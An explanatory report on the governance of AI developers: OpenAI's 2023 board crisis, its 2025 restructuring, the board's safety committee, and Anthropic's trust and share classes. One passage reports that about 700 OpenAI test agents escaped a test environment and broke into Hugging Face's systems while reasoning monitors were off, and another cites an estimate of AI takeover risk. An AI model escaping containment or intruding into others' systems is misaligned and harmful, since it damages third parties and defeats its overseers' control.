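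That weekend the board also discussed merging OpenAI with its rival Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge, according to Sutskever's sworn testimony of October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). He did not know which side had proposed the merger. He opposed it, recalled that the other directors were much more open to it, and said the talks ended very quickly because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. The idea had a basis in OpenAI's 2019 declaration that it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if investors then received nothing.

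On Sunday the two sides were negotiating over who would sit on the board. Altman texted Murati that D'Angelo was trying to get the directors to agree on a new board, but that he and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had told D'Angelo it would not work. The directors issued a statement standing by their decision, then replaced Murati, who by now wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, an outsider who had run the streaming site Twitch.

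Nadella responded by offering jobs at Microsoft to Altman, Brockman and every other OpenAI employee. In an open letter, staff threatened to accept unless the directors resigned and Altman and Brockman returned. About 700 of some 770 employees soon signed, and Field puts the eventual number above 750. Murati's name was listed first. By Monday morning the signatories included Sutskever, who had helped decide to dismiss Altman three days earlier.

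On 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats, while D'Angelo kept his. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined the board. Altman regained his seat in March 2024. Microsoft received a board observer without a vote. According to an OpenAI statement in the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft’s answer to OpenAI inquiry* (2023), the observer had no authority over the company.

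### What the directors said they had not been told

The announcement left the public to guess what Altman had failed to disclose. The fullest answer under oath comes from McCauley's deposition, which Heath quotes. She confirmed six incidents that had weighed with the directors. By her account, Altman

- dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board;
- claimed that OpenAI's internal safety board had approved three enhancements to its GPT-4 model;
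- did not disclose that a test of GPT-4 in India had gone ahead without that board's review;
- did not tell the directors about ChatGPT before its release;
- misreported McCauley as having said that Toner should obviously leave the board;
- misreported the legal department as having said that a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need safety review.

The best evidence concerns the release of ChatGPT. In *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported from the courtroom that Toner testified she had learned of the release from screenshots on Twitter. She said she was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. Shivon Zilis, also a director at the time, testified that the entire board had voiced extreme concern. Musk's lawyers represented Zilis at the trial, but her account agrees with Toner's and McCauley's.

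The claim about GPT-4 Turbo has fewer independent sources than it seems to. McCauley said she had seen screenshots, and Sutskever included the episode in a memo to the independent directors, but his screenshots and information came from Murati. He had not asked the company's lawyer about it and did not know whether the model had gone through safety review. Murati gave first-hand evidence under oath. Asked whether Altman had been telling the truth when he told her that the legal team had cleared a model to skip the review, she answered no, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*.

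Toner also testified about OpenAI's startup fund, which invested in young AI companies. D'Angelo heard questions about the fund's structure at a dinner, emailed Altman and other executives about it, and learned that Altman owned it. Altman had been serving as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. At the trial he said that he had never received money from the fund and had owned it only temporarily, because he was the one executive without OpenAI equity (Lopatto, 2026). He also spoke more generally of misunderstandings and told the court, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

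Much of the remaining testimony is about who would sit on the board. In April 2023 Altman told the directors by email that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large, because Quora sold access to several companies' models. Toner thought this plainly fell short of the standard the board had agreed on, and took it for an excuse to remove a director who had begun to supervise the company more actively. When the board tried to add a safety specialist, it considered four researchers, including Paul Christiano. Altman generally proposed people from commercial startups, and the board deadlocked. (Christiano does sit on the board now, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.)

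Sutskever had thought about replacing Altman for at least a year before the dismissal. He testified that he was waiting until the majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors left in quick succession. At the independent directors' request, he then wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against each other. He sent it by disappearing email because he feared a leak, and kept it from Altman because he believed Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. The memo named several people as possible witnesses, but Sutskever did not know of any director who had spoken to them.

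Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, gave colleagues a more personal explanation in an email of 19 November, which Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026) reprints in part. He wrote that Sutskever had been increasingly at odds with Altman over a variety of issues. Scott was an outsider, and his company wanted Altman back. Rivalry may well have motivated Sutskever, but it does not explain the other three votes, since Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo had their own grievances about what Altman told the board.

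### The outside review

In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI released a summary but, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) notes, did not publish the report.

According to the summary, the directors had stated their reasons accurately in the announcement. They had dismissed Altman because they no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors and customers. They had acted hastily, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. WilmerHale concluded that the dismissal was within the board's broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

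The last two findings are compatible, and neither shows who was right. A board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts, but very little conduct would oblige it to. The finding about safety can also be reconciled with McCauley's testimony, although three of her six incidents involve safety reviews. She objected to what Altman had said or left out about those reviews, and a director can do so without believing that any product was dangerous. Concerns about candor and safety are still closely related for a board that depends on the chief executive for its information.

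The review's independence is also in dispute. The new board commissioned it while deciding whether to keep Altman. McCauley testified that Altman had earlier proposed Taylor as a director, and that she doubted Taylor could be impartial about him. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor or Summers. Zilis complained that the firm had not told the public what really happened. Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024) reports a joint statement in which Toner and McCauley said they had told the investigators about deception, manipulation and resistance to oversight, terms that do not appear in OpenAI's summary.

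### Why the board could not hold out

The board had considerable legal powers, and exercised several of them within three days.

| Power | What the board did with it |
|---|---|
| Dismiss and appoint the chief executive | Dismissed Altman, appointed Murati, then replaced her with Shear |
| Remove and add directors | Removed Altman and Brockman, but added nobody until the settlement |
| Merge with another developer | Held brief talks with Anthropic |
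| Declare that OpenAI had reached AGI | Made no such declaration |

Under the contract at the time, a declaration of AGI would have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology (Transformer, *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*). But nobody could plausibly have declared AGI in 2023.

No shareholder, court or regulator overruled the board. After Sutskever changed his mind, the other three of the four remaining directors could still outvote him. Altman's supporters had to persuade the directors to resign, and on Monday morning Murati texted Scott that they were close to resigning.

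The board could not make employees work for it, however, and they had an unusually good alternative. Microsoft had the computing power, Altman was ready to lead, and according to Musk's filing, Microsoft already had rights to everything OpenAI had developed short of AGI. In a text to Altman and Nadella, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, put the cost of paying employees for their shares at $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's. Those shares might have been worth little if most of the staff left, so employees had a financial interest in the outcome as well as loyalty. Sutskever denied under oath that he had worried about his own stake, and said he had changed sides because he thought OpenAI would be destroyed.

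A board that put the mission first might in principle have accepted the destruction of the company. Sutskever recalled a meeting at which executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He remembered Toner replying that it would be consistent. Her answer makes sense if destroying the company would have stopped work that the directors thought was in the wrong hands. But if the staff had moved to Microsoft together, they would have continued the same work under Altman, with no nonprofit board above him. Refusing to reinstate him could then have defeated the board's own purpose, even if the directors cared nothing about money.

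It is uncertain whether the staff would have moved together. Signing a letter is easy, and buying out their shares would have been very expensive. Murati was worried about losing researchers to Google's AI laboratory or to Musk, and scattering them might have slowed the work. The directors had a few days to guess whether the staff would move together or scatter, with almost the whole company against them.

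One could conclude that the board's formal control was empty. During the crisis, Fortune (2023) quoted a business school expert as saying that the board could essentially decide things unilaterally, and within two days the board had given way to people with no vote. Means had allowed for something similar when he made an exception for a bank that dictates policy to a company that owes it money. Zilis testified that the episode changed her view of the Microsoft deal. She recalled Nadella saying that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", which she took to mean complete control.

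The settlement suggests that the directors' power was worth something, since Altman would otherwise have had no reason to bargain over it. He returned without a board seat and under investigation. D'Angelo, whom he had tried to remove in April, stayed on the board. Microsoft proposed 14 people for the new board, according to Nadella's testimony, but only one of them, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, joined, and not until months later (Lopatto, 2026).

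Other evidence also suggests that the board had real power and used it badly. Nadella testified that he never got details of why the board had dismissed Altman, and called the directors' handling of it "amateur city". Murati testified that the board had not followed a process people could trust. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. His criticism may be biased, because he still had a stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers, but WilmerHale and Murati found similar faults.

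The board's worst mistake may have been to appoint Murati without first securing her public support. Her complaints about Altman had helped persuade the directors to dismiss him, and she could have told the staff so. Toner testified that Murati seemed uninterested in doing this and was waiting to see which way the wind would blow: "she didn't realize that she was the wind." Murati did not want to stay as interim chief executive unless the board could make its decision legitimate, so she and the board were each waiting for the other to explain the dismissal to the staff.

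But the directors had a reason for secrecy. They needed four of the six votes, which meant all three independents and Sutskever. Altman had already tried to remove D'Angelo. That autumn, after Toner published an article praising Anthropic, he had also discussed removing her with Sutskever, who at one point supported the idea. If Altman had learned of the plan and one of the four had changed their mind, the board would have split three to three. Warning Microsoft or consulting senior staff would have made a leak more likely, but because the board did neither, it had no allies on Friday afternoon.

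The reasons for secrecy before the dismissal do not explain why the directors said so little afterwards. They could have given examples to support their decision, published a plan for the staff's shares and named a successor the staff respected. Legal risk may have held them back, since Altman's texts to Murati mention possible lawsuits against him. A fuller explanation would probably have won over some employees and might have won over Murati. It is much less clear whether it could have kept enough of them, because the shares, Microsoft's offer and Altman's popularity would all have remained. The board had the power to dismiss Altman, but keeping him out also required a successor the staff would work for, which the bylaws could not provide.

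Fortune (2025) reported that investors told Altman they did not want a nonprofit board to be able to put their money at risk again, and that his wish to satisfy them became a main reason for the restructuring OpenAI completed in October 2025.

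## OpenAI since 2025: a foundation appoints the directors

OpenAI's first restructuring plan, announced in December 2024, would have freed investors from the nonprofit board's control. A new public benefit corporation would have run the business, while the nonprofit kept a minority stake and spent its money on health care, education and science. But OpenAI needed no objection from the attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters and charitable assets. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review in October 2024. Under state law she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

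In May 2025, after pressure from both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC, which has the same mission as the foundation.

### Who owns the shares

According to OpenAI, the Foundation held 26 per cent of OpenAI Group at the closing, Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent. OpenAI does not say how the 47 per cent is split between these employees and investors. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) valued the Foundation's stake at 130 billion dollars and Microsoft's at 135 billion. Transformer noted that Altman, the chief executive, reportedly took no shares in the new company.

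All these holders have ordinary equity, and the caps on investors' profits are gone. At ordinary levels of success, the Foundation now has a much larger share of OpenAI's value than the roughly 2 per cent the nonprofit had before. But it will receive less than under the caps if AGI brings in enormous profits, which the caps would have diverted to the public. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Transformer cites, argued that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares.

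To compensate for the lost upside, the Foundation also received a warrant, a contractual right to more shares if OpenAI Group's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Based on the October 2025 valuation of about $500 billion, a tenfold rise would value the company at roughly $5 trillion, before counting any new shares. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant could bring. The campaign group Not For Private Gain worried in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the warrant would tempt the Foundation to favour speed over caution. By OpenAI's description, the payout depends on the share price at the end of the 15 years, so moving quickly would not be enough to earn it. But the warrant does reward taking risks, because it pays nothing if the price rises ninefold and a great deal if it rises twentyfold.

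New investment has since diluted everyone's stake, but OpenAI's page gives only the split at closing. Investors committed 122 billion dollars in March 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). By June the company was valued at 852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. If that valuation included the new money, the new investors received about 14 per cent of the company (122 ÷ 852). If neither the Foundation nor Microsoft bought any of the new shares, their stakes fell to about 22 and 23 per cent respectively. At 22 per cent, the Foundation's shares were worth about 190 billion dollars, which is consistent with the estimate of close to 200 billion in Not For Private Gain (2026) in September.

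### The shares that choose the board

In Means's terms, the Foundation has control through a legal device, Class N common stock, which only the Foundation holds. As long as it keeps this stock, its board alone appoints the directors of OpenAI Group and can remove them, under the memorandum of understanding that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI. This right does not depend on the size of the Foundation's economic stake, because the memorandum sets no minimum.

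OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval before it changes its public benefit purpose or governance guidelines, sells the company or material assets, issues more Class N stock, or amends its charter in ways that specifically harm the Class N holder. It needs the same approval to create other shares that vote for directors, except for some shares issued in acquisitions.

OpenAI says the Foundation still controls the business and can replace directors at any time. Not For Private Gain's 2025 statement called the new arrangement a significant downgrade. The old nonprofit managed the commercial company and could make any decision for it. The Foundation can choose the directors who make those decisions, but it can overrule them directly only on safety and security and on a short list of changes that need its approval. It also lost the right to govern AGI, which the old structure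 reserved for the nonprofit. The Foundation does have control in Means's sense, but replacing directors is a clumsy way to stop a single product or lobbying campaign.

The company's charter lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months, a power that OpenAI leaves out of its summary. If each ordinary share has one vote and the Foundation votes its original 26 per cent against a removal, the other shareholders would need nine-tenths of the remaining votes (66.7 ÷ 74), which they could not reach without Microsoft. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that investors would use this power against directors who put the mission first. Investors might do this, but they could not install a director of their own, because the Foundation would choose the replacement.

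Dismissing the chief executive has also become harder. In 2023 a simple majority of the nonprofit board was enough. Bylaws adopted in October 2025 require two-thirds of OpenAI Group's non-employee directors, according to *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), an article in the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks. The article describes an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor and Musk's expert witness. OpenAI Group appears to have eight non-employee directors, so six would have to agree and three could block a dismissal. A majority of the Foundation's board could avoid this by first removing those three, but in the meantime a popular chief executive could rally staff and investors.

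### What the two states obtained

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI on 27 October 2025, and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement of no objection the next day. The two documents have nearly identical terms, in which Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions.

The memorandum's most important term suspends, for safety and security issues, the PBC director's ordinary duty to balance profit with public benefit. On those issues, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The ordinary duty still applies to everything else, including matters such as lobbying, where money and mission could easily conflict. The memorandum does not define the limits of safety and security issues, but they include everything the Safety and Security Committee decides.

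This committee belongs to the Foundation's board and oversees safety practices in developing and deploying models. Its chair cannot be a director of OpenAI Group, but can observe all meetings of the Group's board and receives the information its directors receive. The committee can require safeguards, including a halt to a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The memorandum also provides for a contract that gives the committee an effective right to approve OpenAI Group's safety-related actions.

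The only kind of stop order the memorandum names is halting a release. It is less clear whether the committee can halt training, or the testing and internal use of an unreleased model. That depends on that contract and on a September 2024 board resolution, neither of which OpenAI has published.

The states also get warning of some changes. The Foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of the following:

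- a change of control of OpenAI Group;
- a change to the mission in the company's charter;
- a charter amendment that ends the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors or materially weakens its Class N stock;
- a move of either headquarters out of California.

Delaware gets the same notice, except about the headquarters. The California attorney general can hire experts to examine the proposal at the Foundation's expense, but cannot veto it. The 21-day notice period gives the states time to go to court.

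The memorandum sets no penalties, sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and ends only if both parties consent in writing. Bonta's office relied on what OpenAI had told it when it accepted the restructuring, and both states reserved the right to go to court, as Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* points out. Both also keep their general power over charities, so in principle they could act against Foundation directors who appoint people hostile to the mission, or against committee members who allow a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons.

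| Commitment | Who could enforce it | How it could lapse or weaken |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation alone appoints directors | The Foundation and the states | The Foundation gives up its Class N stock or agrees to a charter change, after notice |
| Only the mission counts in safety and security decisions | The Foundation, by replacing directors, and the states | The Foundation approves a charter change, or directors read "safety and security" narrowly |
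| The committee can halt a release | The Foundation, under its contract, and the states | The Foundation's board cuts the committee's authority, after notice |
| OpenAI Group gives the Foundation the staff, models and research it reasonably needs, free of charge | The Foundation, under its contract, and the states | The Foundation agrees to end the contract, or asks for little |
| OpenAI Group works by the OpenAI Charter, a published statement of principles | The states | The company interprets it loosely, since it is not part of the certificate of incorporation |
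| Yearly public reports and regular meetings with state officials | The states | The parties agree to end the arrangement, or the reports say little |

In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI before OpenAI does, and to help it instead. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company would decide that a project had come that close.

The Foundation's board could agree to changes that weaken the most important terms. The states can object, but they have to notice the problem and be willing to sue. The protection therefore depends heavily on whether the Foundation's directors are independent of the company they oversee.

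### Nine directors on both boards

OpenAI's list of directors, the two appointments of July 2026 and Christiano's appointment in September give the following membership for late 2026.

| Director | Background | OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor | Former co-chief executive of Salesforce | Chair | Chair |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Director | Director |
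| Adam D'Angelo | Head of Quora | Director | Director |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former head of the Gates Foundation | Director | Director |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired US Army general | Director | Director |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Infrastructure investor | Director | Director |
| Nicole Seligman | Lawyer and former Sony executive | Director | Director |
| David Vélez | Head of the digital bank Nubank | Director | Director |
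| Robin Vince | Head of the bank BNY | Director | Director |
| Zico Kolter | Computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University | Director; chairs the Safety and Security Committee | Observer without a vote |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher | Director; sits on the Safety and Security Committee | Apparently no seat |

Fama and Jensen's argument for separating ownership from control relied on different people proposing and approving a decision. Formally, OpenAI has an additional layer of approval, because executives propose, OpenAI Group's board approves, and the Foundation oversees that board. But nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board they oversee. If OpenAI Group's board wanted to weaken the Class N stock to please investors, nine of the eleven people voting on the Foundation's consent would already have dealt with the proposal as OpenAI Group directors. Those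 nine would also be judging their own work if they had to decide whether OpenAI Group's board was failing.

These nine directors owe different duties in each role. At the Foundation they serve the mission and the public, while at OpenAI Group they must also consider the shareholders, except on safety and security issues. The states address this difference with annual training, which OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide.

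OpenAI says the boards overlap to avoid fragmented governance and to make sure that mission and commercial success advance together. This reasoning has some merit, because the independent directors complained in 2023 that they learned too little about the company, and a separate board of part-time outsiders might know even less. But a person can stay informed without having a vote, as Kolter can attend every meeting of OpenAI Group's board without being one of its directors.

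Not For Private Gain argued in a footnote to its 2025 statement that if most Foundation directors are loyal primarily to OpenAI Group, their exclusive right to appoint its board mainly protects them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The statement cited a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off an unsolicited bid from Musk. If the directors did put OpenAI Group first, the Foundation's right to appoint the board would work much like the proxy machinery of 1929, which managers used to name their own successors.

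Axios judged in *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) that a Foundation board could in theory dismiss Altman again, but that he had made this extremely unlikely and had the board much more tightly under his control. Altman has only one vote in eleven, and Kolter and Christiano are not obvious allies. But only D'Angelo remains of the four directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, and most of the other current directors joined after Altman had shown that staff and investors would back him against a board.

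Both states required a second director to serve only on the Foundation's board by late October 2026. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), published on 9 September, Christiano wrote that he was joining the nonprofit's board and its Safety and Security Committee. If he has no seat at OpenAI Group, that meets Delaware's condition of two such directors. California's memorandum refers to "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit) besides the committee's chair. Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed it, so it could be read strictly to mean that one of the original directors still has to leave OpenAI Group's board. OpenAI's own description supports the strict reading, because it says a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only there, but the clause's purpose of having more people without divided loyalties does not support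 it.

Christiano is willing to criticise the industry he helps oversee. In his statement he wrote that AI companies, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. In November he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10 per cent and said AI labs should stop their work on algorithms "right now" (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). OpenAI has thus given a seat on its safety committee to someone who thinks part of the industry's work should stop, though he needs others' votes to act on that view.

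### The first year under the new terms

Not For Private Gain's assessments have become more critical. In November 2025 the group regretted the restructuring but considered it a substantial improvement on the 2024 proposal. It named five things to watch, including the committee's resources and the choice of a new independent director. In September 2026, shortly before Christiano joined, it reviewed the 20 commitments and judged OpenAI compliant on five. It presumed compliance on eight more, mostly because no public evidence suggested otherwise. It called three potentially breached: the mission-only rule, the supply of resources to the Foundation, and the independence of the directors. The remaining four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due.

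The best evidence that the Safety and Security Committee has any effect is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. He said the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He recalled no pushback. He did not have to prove that these delays mattered, and the public does not know which models were delayed or for how long.

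The most serious incident of the year involved models that OpenAI was still testing. In July 2026 the company disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that the tests did not need to stop. The company patched a server that the agents had crashed on 4 July and resumed cyber tests three days later. Monitors that read the models' reasoning were not running during those tests.

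The group argues that this calls into question whether OpenAI considers only the mission in its safety decisions. It is strong evidence of poor safety practice but weaker evidence of a breach, because the rule limits the reasons directors may act on and does not guarantee good judgment. Engineers who cared only about the mission could have made the same mistakes. Proving a breach would take records of what the directors knew and considered, which is why the group asked in 2025 for written reasons at the time of each important decision. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing its investigation.

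The complaint about resources is harder to answer. The committee consists of part-time directors, and in September the Foundation had no chief executive and no publicly known staff for overseeing OpenAI Group, although it had hired people to give away money. At the trial, Taylor called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described OpenAI Group as the part that "ensures safety". The Foundation's contract with OpenAI Group entitles it to whatever staff and technology it reasonably needs, and its own board makes the final decision in a disagreement. If the Foundation lacks staff, either OpenAI Group has broken the contract or the Foundation has not asked for them. The second explanation is plausible because the two boards overlap.

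The two sides use different standards of independence. The memorandum requires a majority of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent, meaning that they are not employees and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. The board itself decides whether a relationship could do so. Altman is the only employee on the board, but Not For Private Gain says that most directors have business ties to OpenAI, and that Vélez and Vince both run companies that OpenAI profiles on its website as customers. A customer may well prefer early access to a long delay, even without wanting unsafe products.

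### Plans to list the shares

OpenAI was still a private company at the start of December 2026. In June it announced that it had confidentially filed for an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares on a stock exchange. In September Altman ruled out a listing that year, giving the demands of safety and alignment work as a reason (Ma, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, 2026). On 1 December EconoTimes reported that the company now expected to list in the first half of 2027 (*OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).

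Fundraising may also have affected the timing. In September, OpenAI had hoped to raise $30 billion privately at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but it cut those targets to $20 billion and $1.25 trillion when investors showed less interest than expected. It had reportedly raised $11 billion by early November (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*), and the round was still open in December.

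A listing alone would not end the Foundation's control, because the Foundation would still appoint every director through its Class N stock even if new shareholders bought most of the equity. OpenAI would then probably qualify as a controlled company (a listed company in which one holder has over half the votes for directors), which would exempt it from some stock exchange rules on independent directors. California's memorandum would still require a majority of independent directors. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm publicly that the Class N powers and the committee's contractual rights will survive the offering. If investors insist on weaker Class N rights, the change would need the consent of the Foundation's board, which would also have to notify the states.

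A prospectus would have to disclose the main shareholders, any stake held by Altman, and the directors' dealings with the company. Listing would also make lawsuits easier. Shareholders of an unlisted Delaware PBC need 2 per cent of its shares to sue directors for failing to balance profit with the public benefit, a stake worth 25 billion dollars at OpenAI's target valuation. In a listed company, shares worth 2 million dollars are enough. Investors could use such suits to defend their own returns as well as the mission, but they could not argue that directors should have weighed profit in a safety decision.

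The Foundation also has a financial interest in the share price. At a valuation of 1.25 trillion dollars, its 22 per cent stake is worth 275 billion. If the committee halted a major release and the shares fell by a tenth, the Foundation would lose 27.5 billion on paper, more than the 25 billion it has promised for curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. A director could sincerely regard that as a loss to the mission. But the rule on safety decisions forbids directors to consider the financial interests of stockholders, including the Foundation, even when the money would go to charity.

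## Anthropic: a trust elects most directors and the founders hold most votes

The OpenAI Foundation both controls OpenAI and owns a large part of it, but Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, separated these roles. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors but has no claim on profits. A Public Benefit Fund, which Anthropic announced in October 2026 to give to charities or otherwise support its mission, owns about 5 per cent of the company but has no ordinary votes. Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Just before the offering closed, it gave its seven co-founders a majority of the votes on most other shareholder matters.

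### The trust from 2023 to 2026

The co-founders left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021. They made it a PBC whose purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Investors could still have used their votes to fill the board with people who cared mainly about profit, so in 2023 Anthropic created the trust and gave it a special class of stock, Class T, with the power to elect some directors at first and a majority later.

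The trust guards Anthropic's mission, but it has less direct control than OpenAI's old nonprofit board, which could make any decision for the business. Trustees choose directors and give advice, but Anthropic's listing documents expressly deny them authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), they also receive advance notice of certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, or a majority of the shares, to someone else. The trustees could then ask the directors they had elected to oppose the deal.

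Since February 2026 the trust has had the right to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors, but it has been slow to elect all four. According to loops, the board looked like this by early October. That the trust elected Liddell is an inference loops made from the other seats.

| Who elected the director | Directors in early October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Common shareholders | Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and chair of the board |
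| Investors with voting preferred stock | Yasmin Razavi |
| The trust | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis; one seat vacant |

Jay Kreps had left the vacant seat in May, a month after Narasimhan joined, so the trust's appointees seem to have outnumbered the other directors for only a few weeks that spring. For at least four months afterward, the trust had a majority only if the vacant seat was counted, and the board could split three to three. The charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

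Anthropic confidentially submitted draft papers for a public share sale on 1 June, days after raising money at a valuation of 965 billion dollars, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reported. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* then reported that the co-founders would get extra votes, which Anthropic's leaders had never had before. Anthropic published its plans on 26 October and amended them several times, and the final price was 83 dollars a share.

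### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before the listing, describes five classes of common stock, two of which consist of a single share each.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total while Class F exists | Yes |
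| N | Mainly strategic business partners, such as Amazon and Google, and the Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires them | Yes, the same as Class A |
| T (one share) | The trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | None |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

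OpenAI and Anthropic both have a class of stock called Class N, but OpenAI's controls the board, while Anthropic's has no votes.

Class N stock sharply separates ownership from control. Amazon owns 14.6 per cent of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4 per cent, according to the final prospectus cited in Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), so together they have a claim on 28 per cent of the profits but no say in who the directors are. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chip designer NVIDIA, bought another 26 billion dollars of Class N stock in a private sale alongside the public offering. If one of these partners sells to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally turn into Class A. The buyer then gets votes that the partner never had, which reduces other Class A holders' share of the vote because the founders keep their 50.1 per cent.

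Class F has a majority in the general vote, which elects three of the seven directors and settles most other matters put to shareholders. Class T has no part in the general vote and elects the other four directors by itself. Popular AI warns against adding the two powers together as if they were percentages of one vote. By Means's test, the trust controls Anthropic through a legal device, and the founders do not control it, although they hold most of the votes.

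### How much the founders own

The founders' economic stake can be estimated from two figures in the October filing. Lichtenberg reports that each co-founder owned about 240 million shares, and that the 846.8 million shares in the Public Benefit Fund were about 5 per cent of the company. The company therefore had about 16.9 billion shares (846.8 million ÷ 0.05), and the founders' part was

7 × 240 million ÷ 16.9 billion ≈ 9.9%

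The offering then added new shares. Zinner puts the public and private sales together at nearly 120 billion dollars, of which about 2 billion went to existing shareholders who sold stock. If the private buyers also paid 83 dollars, the other 118 billion represents about 1.4 billion new shares, and the founders' part falls to

1.68 billion ÷ (16.9 billion + 1.4 billion) ≈ 9.2%

This assumes that the 5 per cent figure did not already account for the new shares. If it did, the answer stays close to 10 per cent. The founders' own sales can hardly change it, since all the selling shareholders together sold only about 24 million shares. At 83 dollars each, 18.3 billion shares are worth about 1.5 trillion dollars, which agrees with the advance valuation in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report.

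Each co-founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their Anthropic equity. According to Lichtenberg, a co-founder keeps a say over the Class F share even after giving away 98 per cent. The table lists these stakes alongside the largest loss to shareholders that a controller would accept under Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis's condition.

| | Founders' share of profits | Wedge, counting only Class F votes | Largest loss to shareholders per dollar of private benefit |
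|---|---|---|---|
| October figures | 9.9% | 40 points | $10 |
| After the listing | 9.2% | 41 points | $11 |
| After giving away 80% | 1.8% | 48 points | $55 |
| After giving away 98% | 0.2% | 50 points | about $550 |

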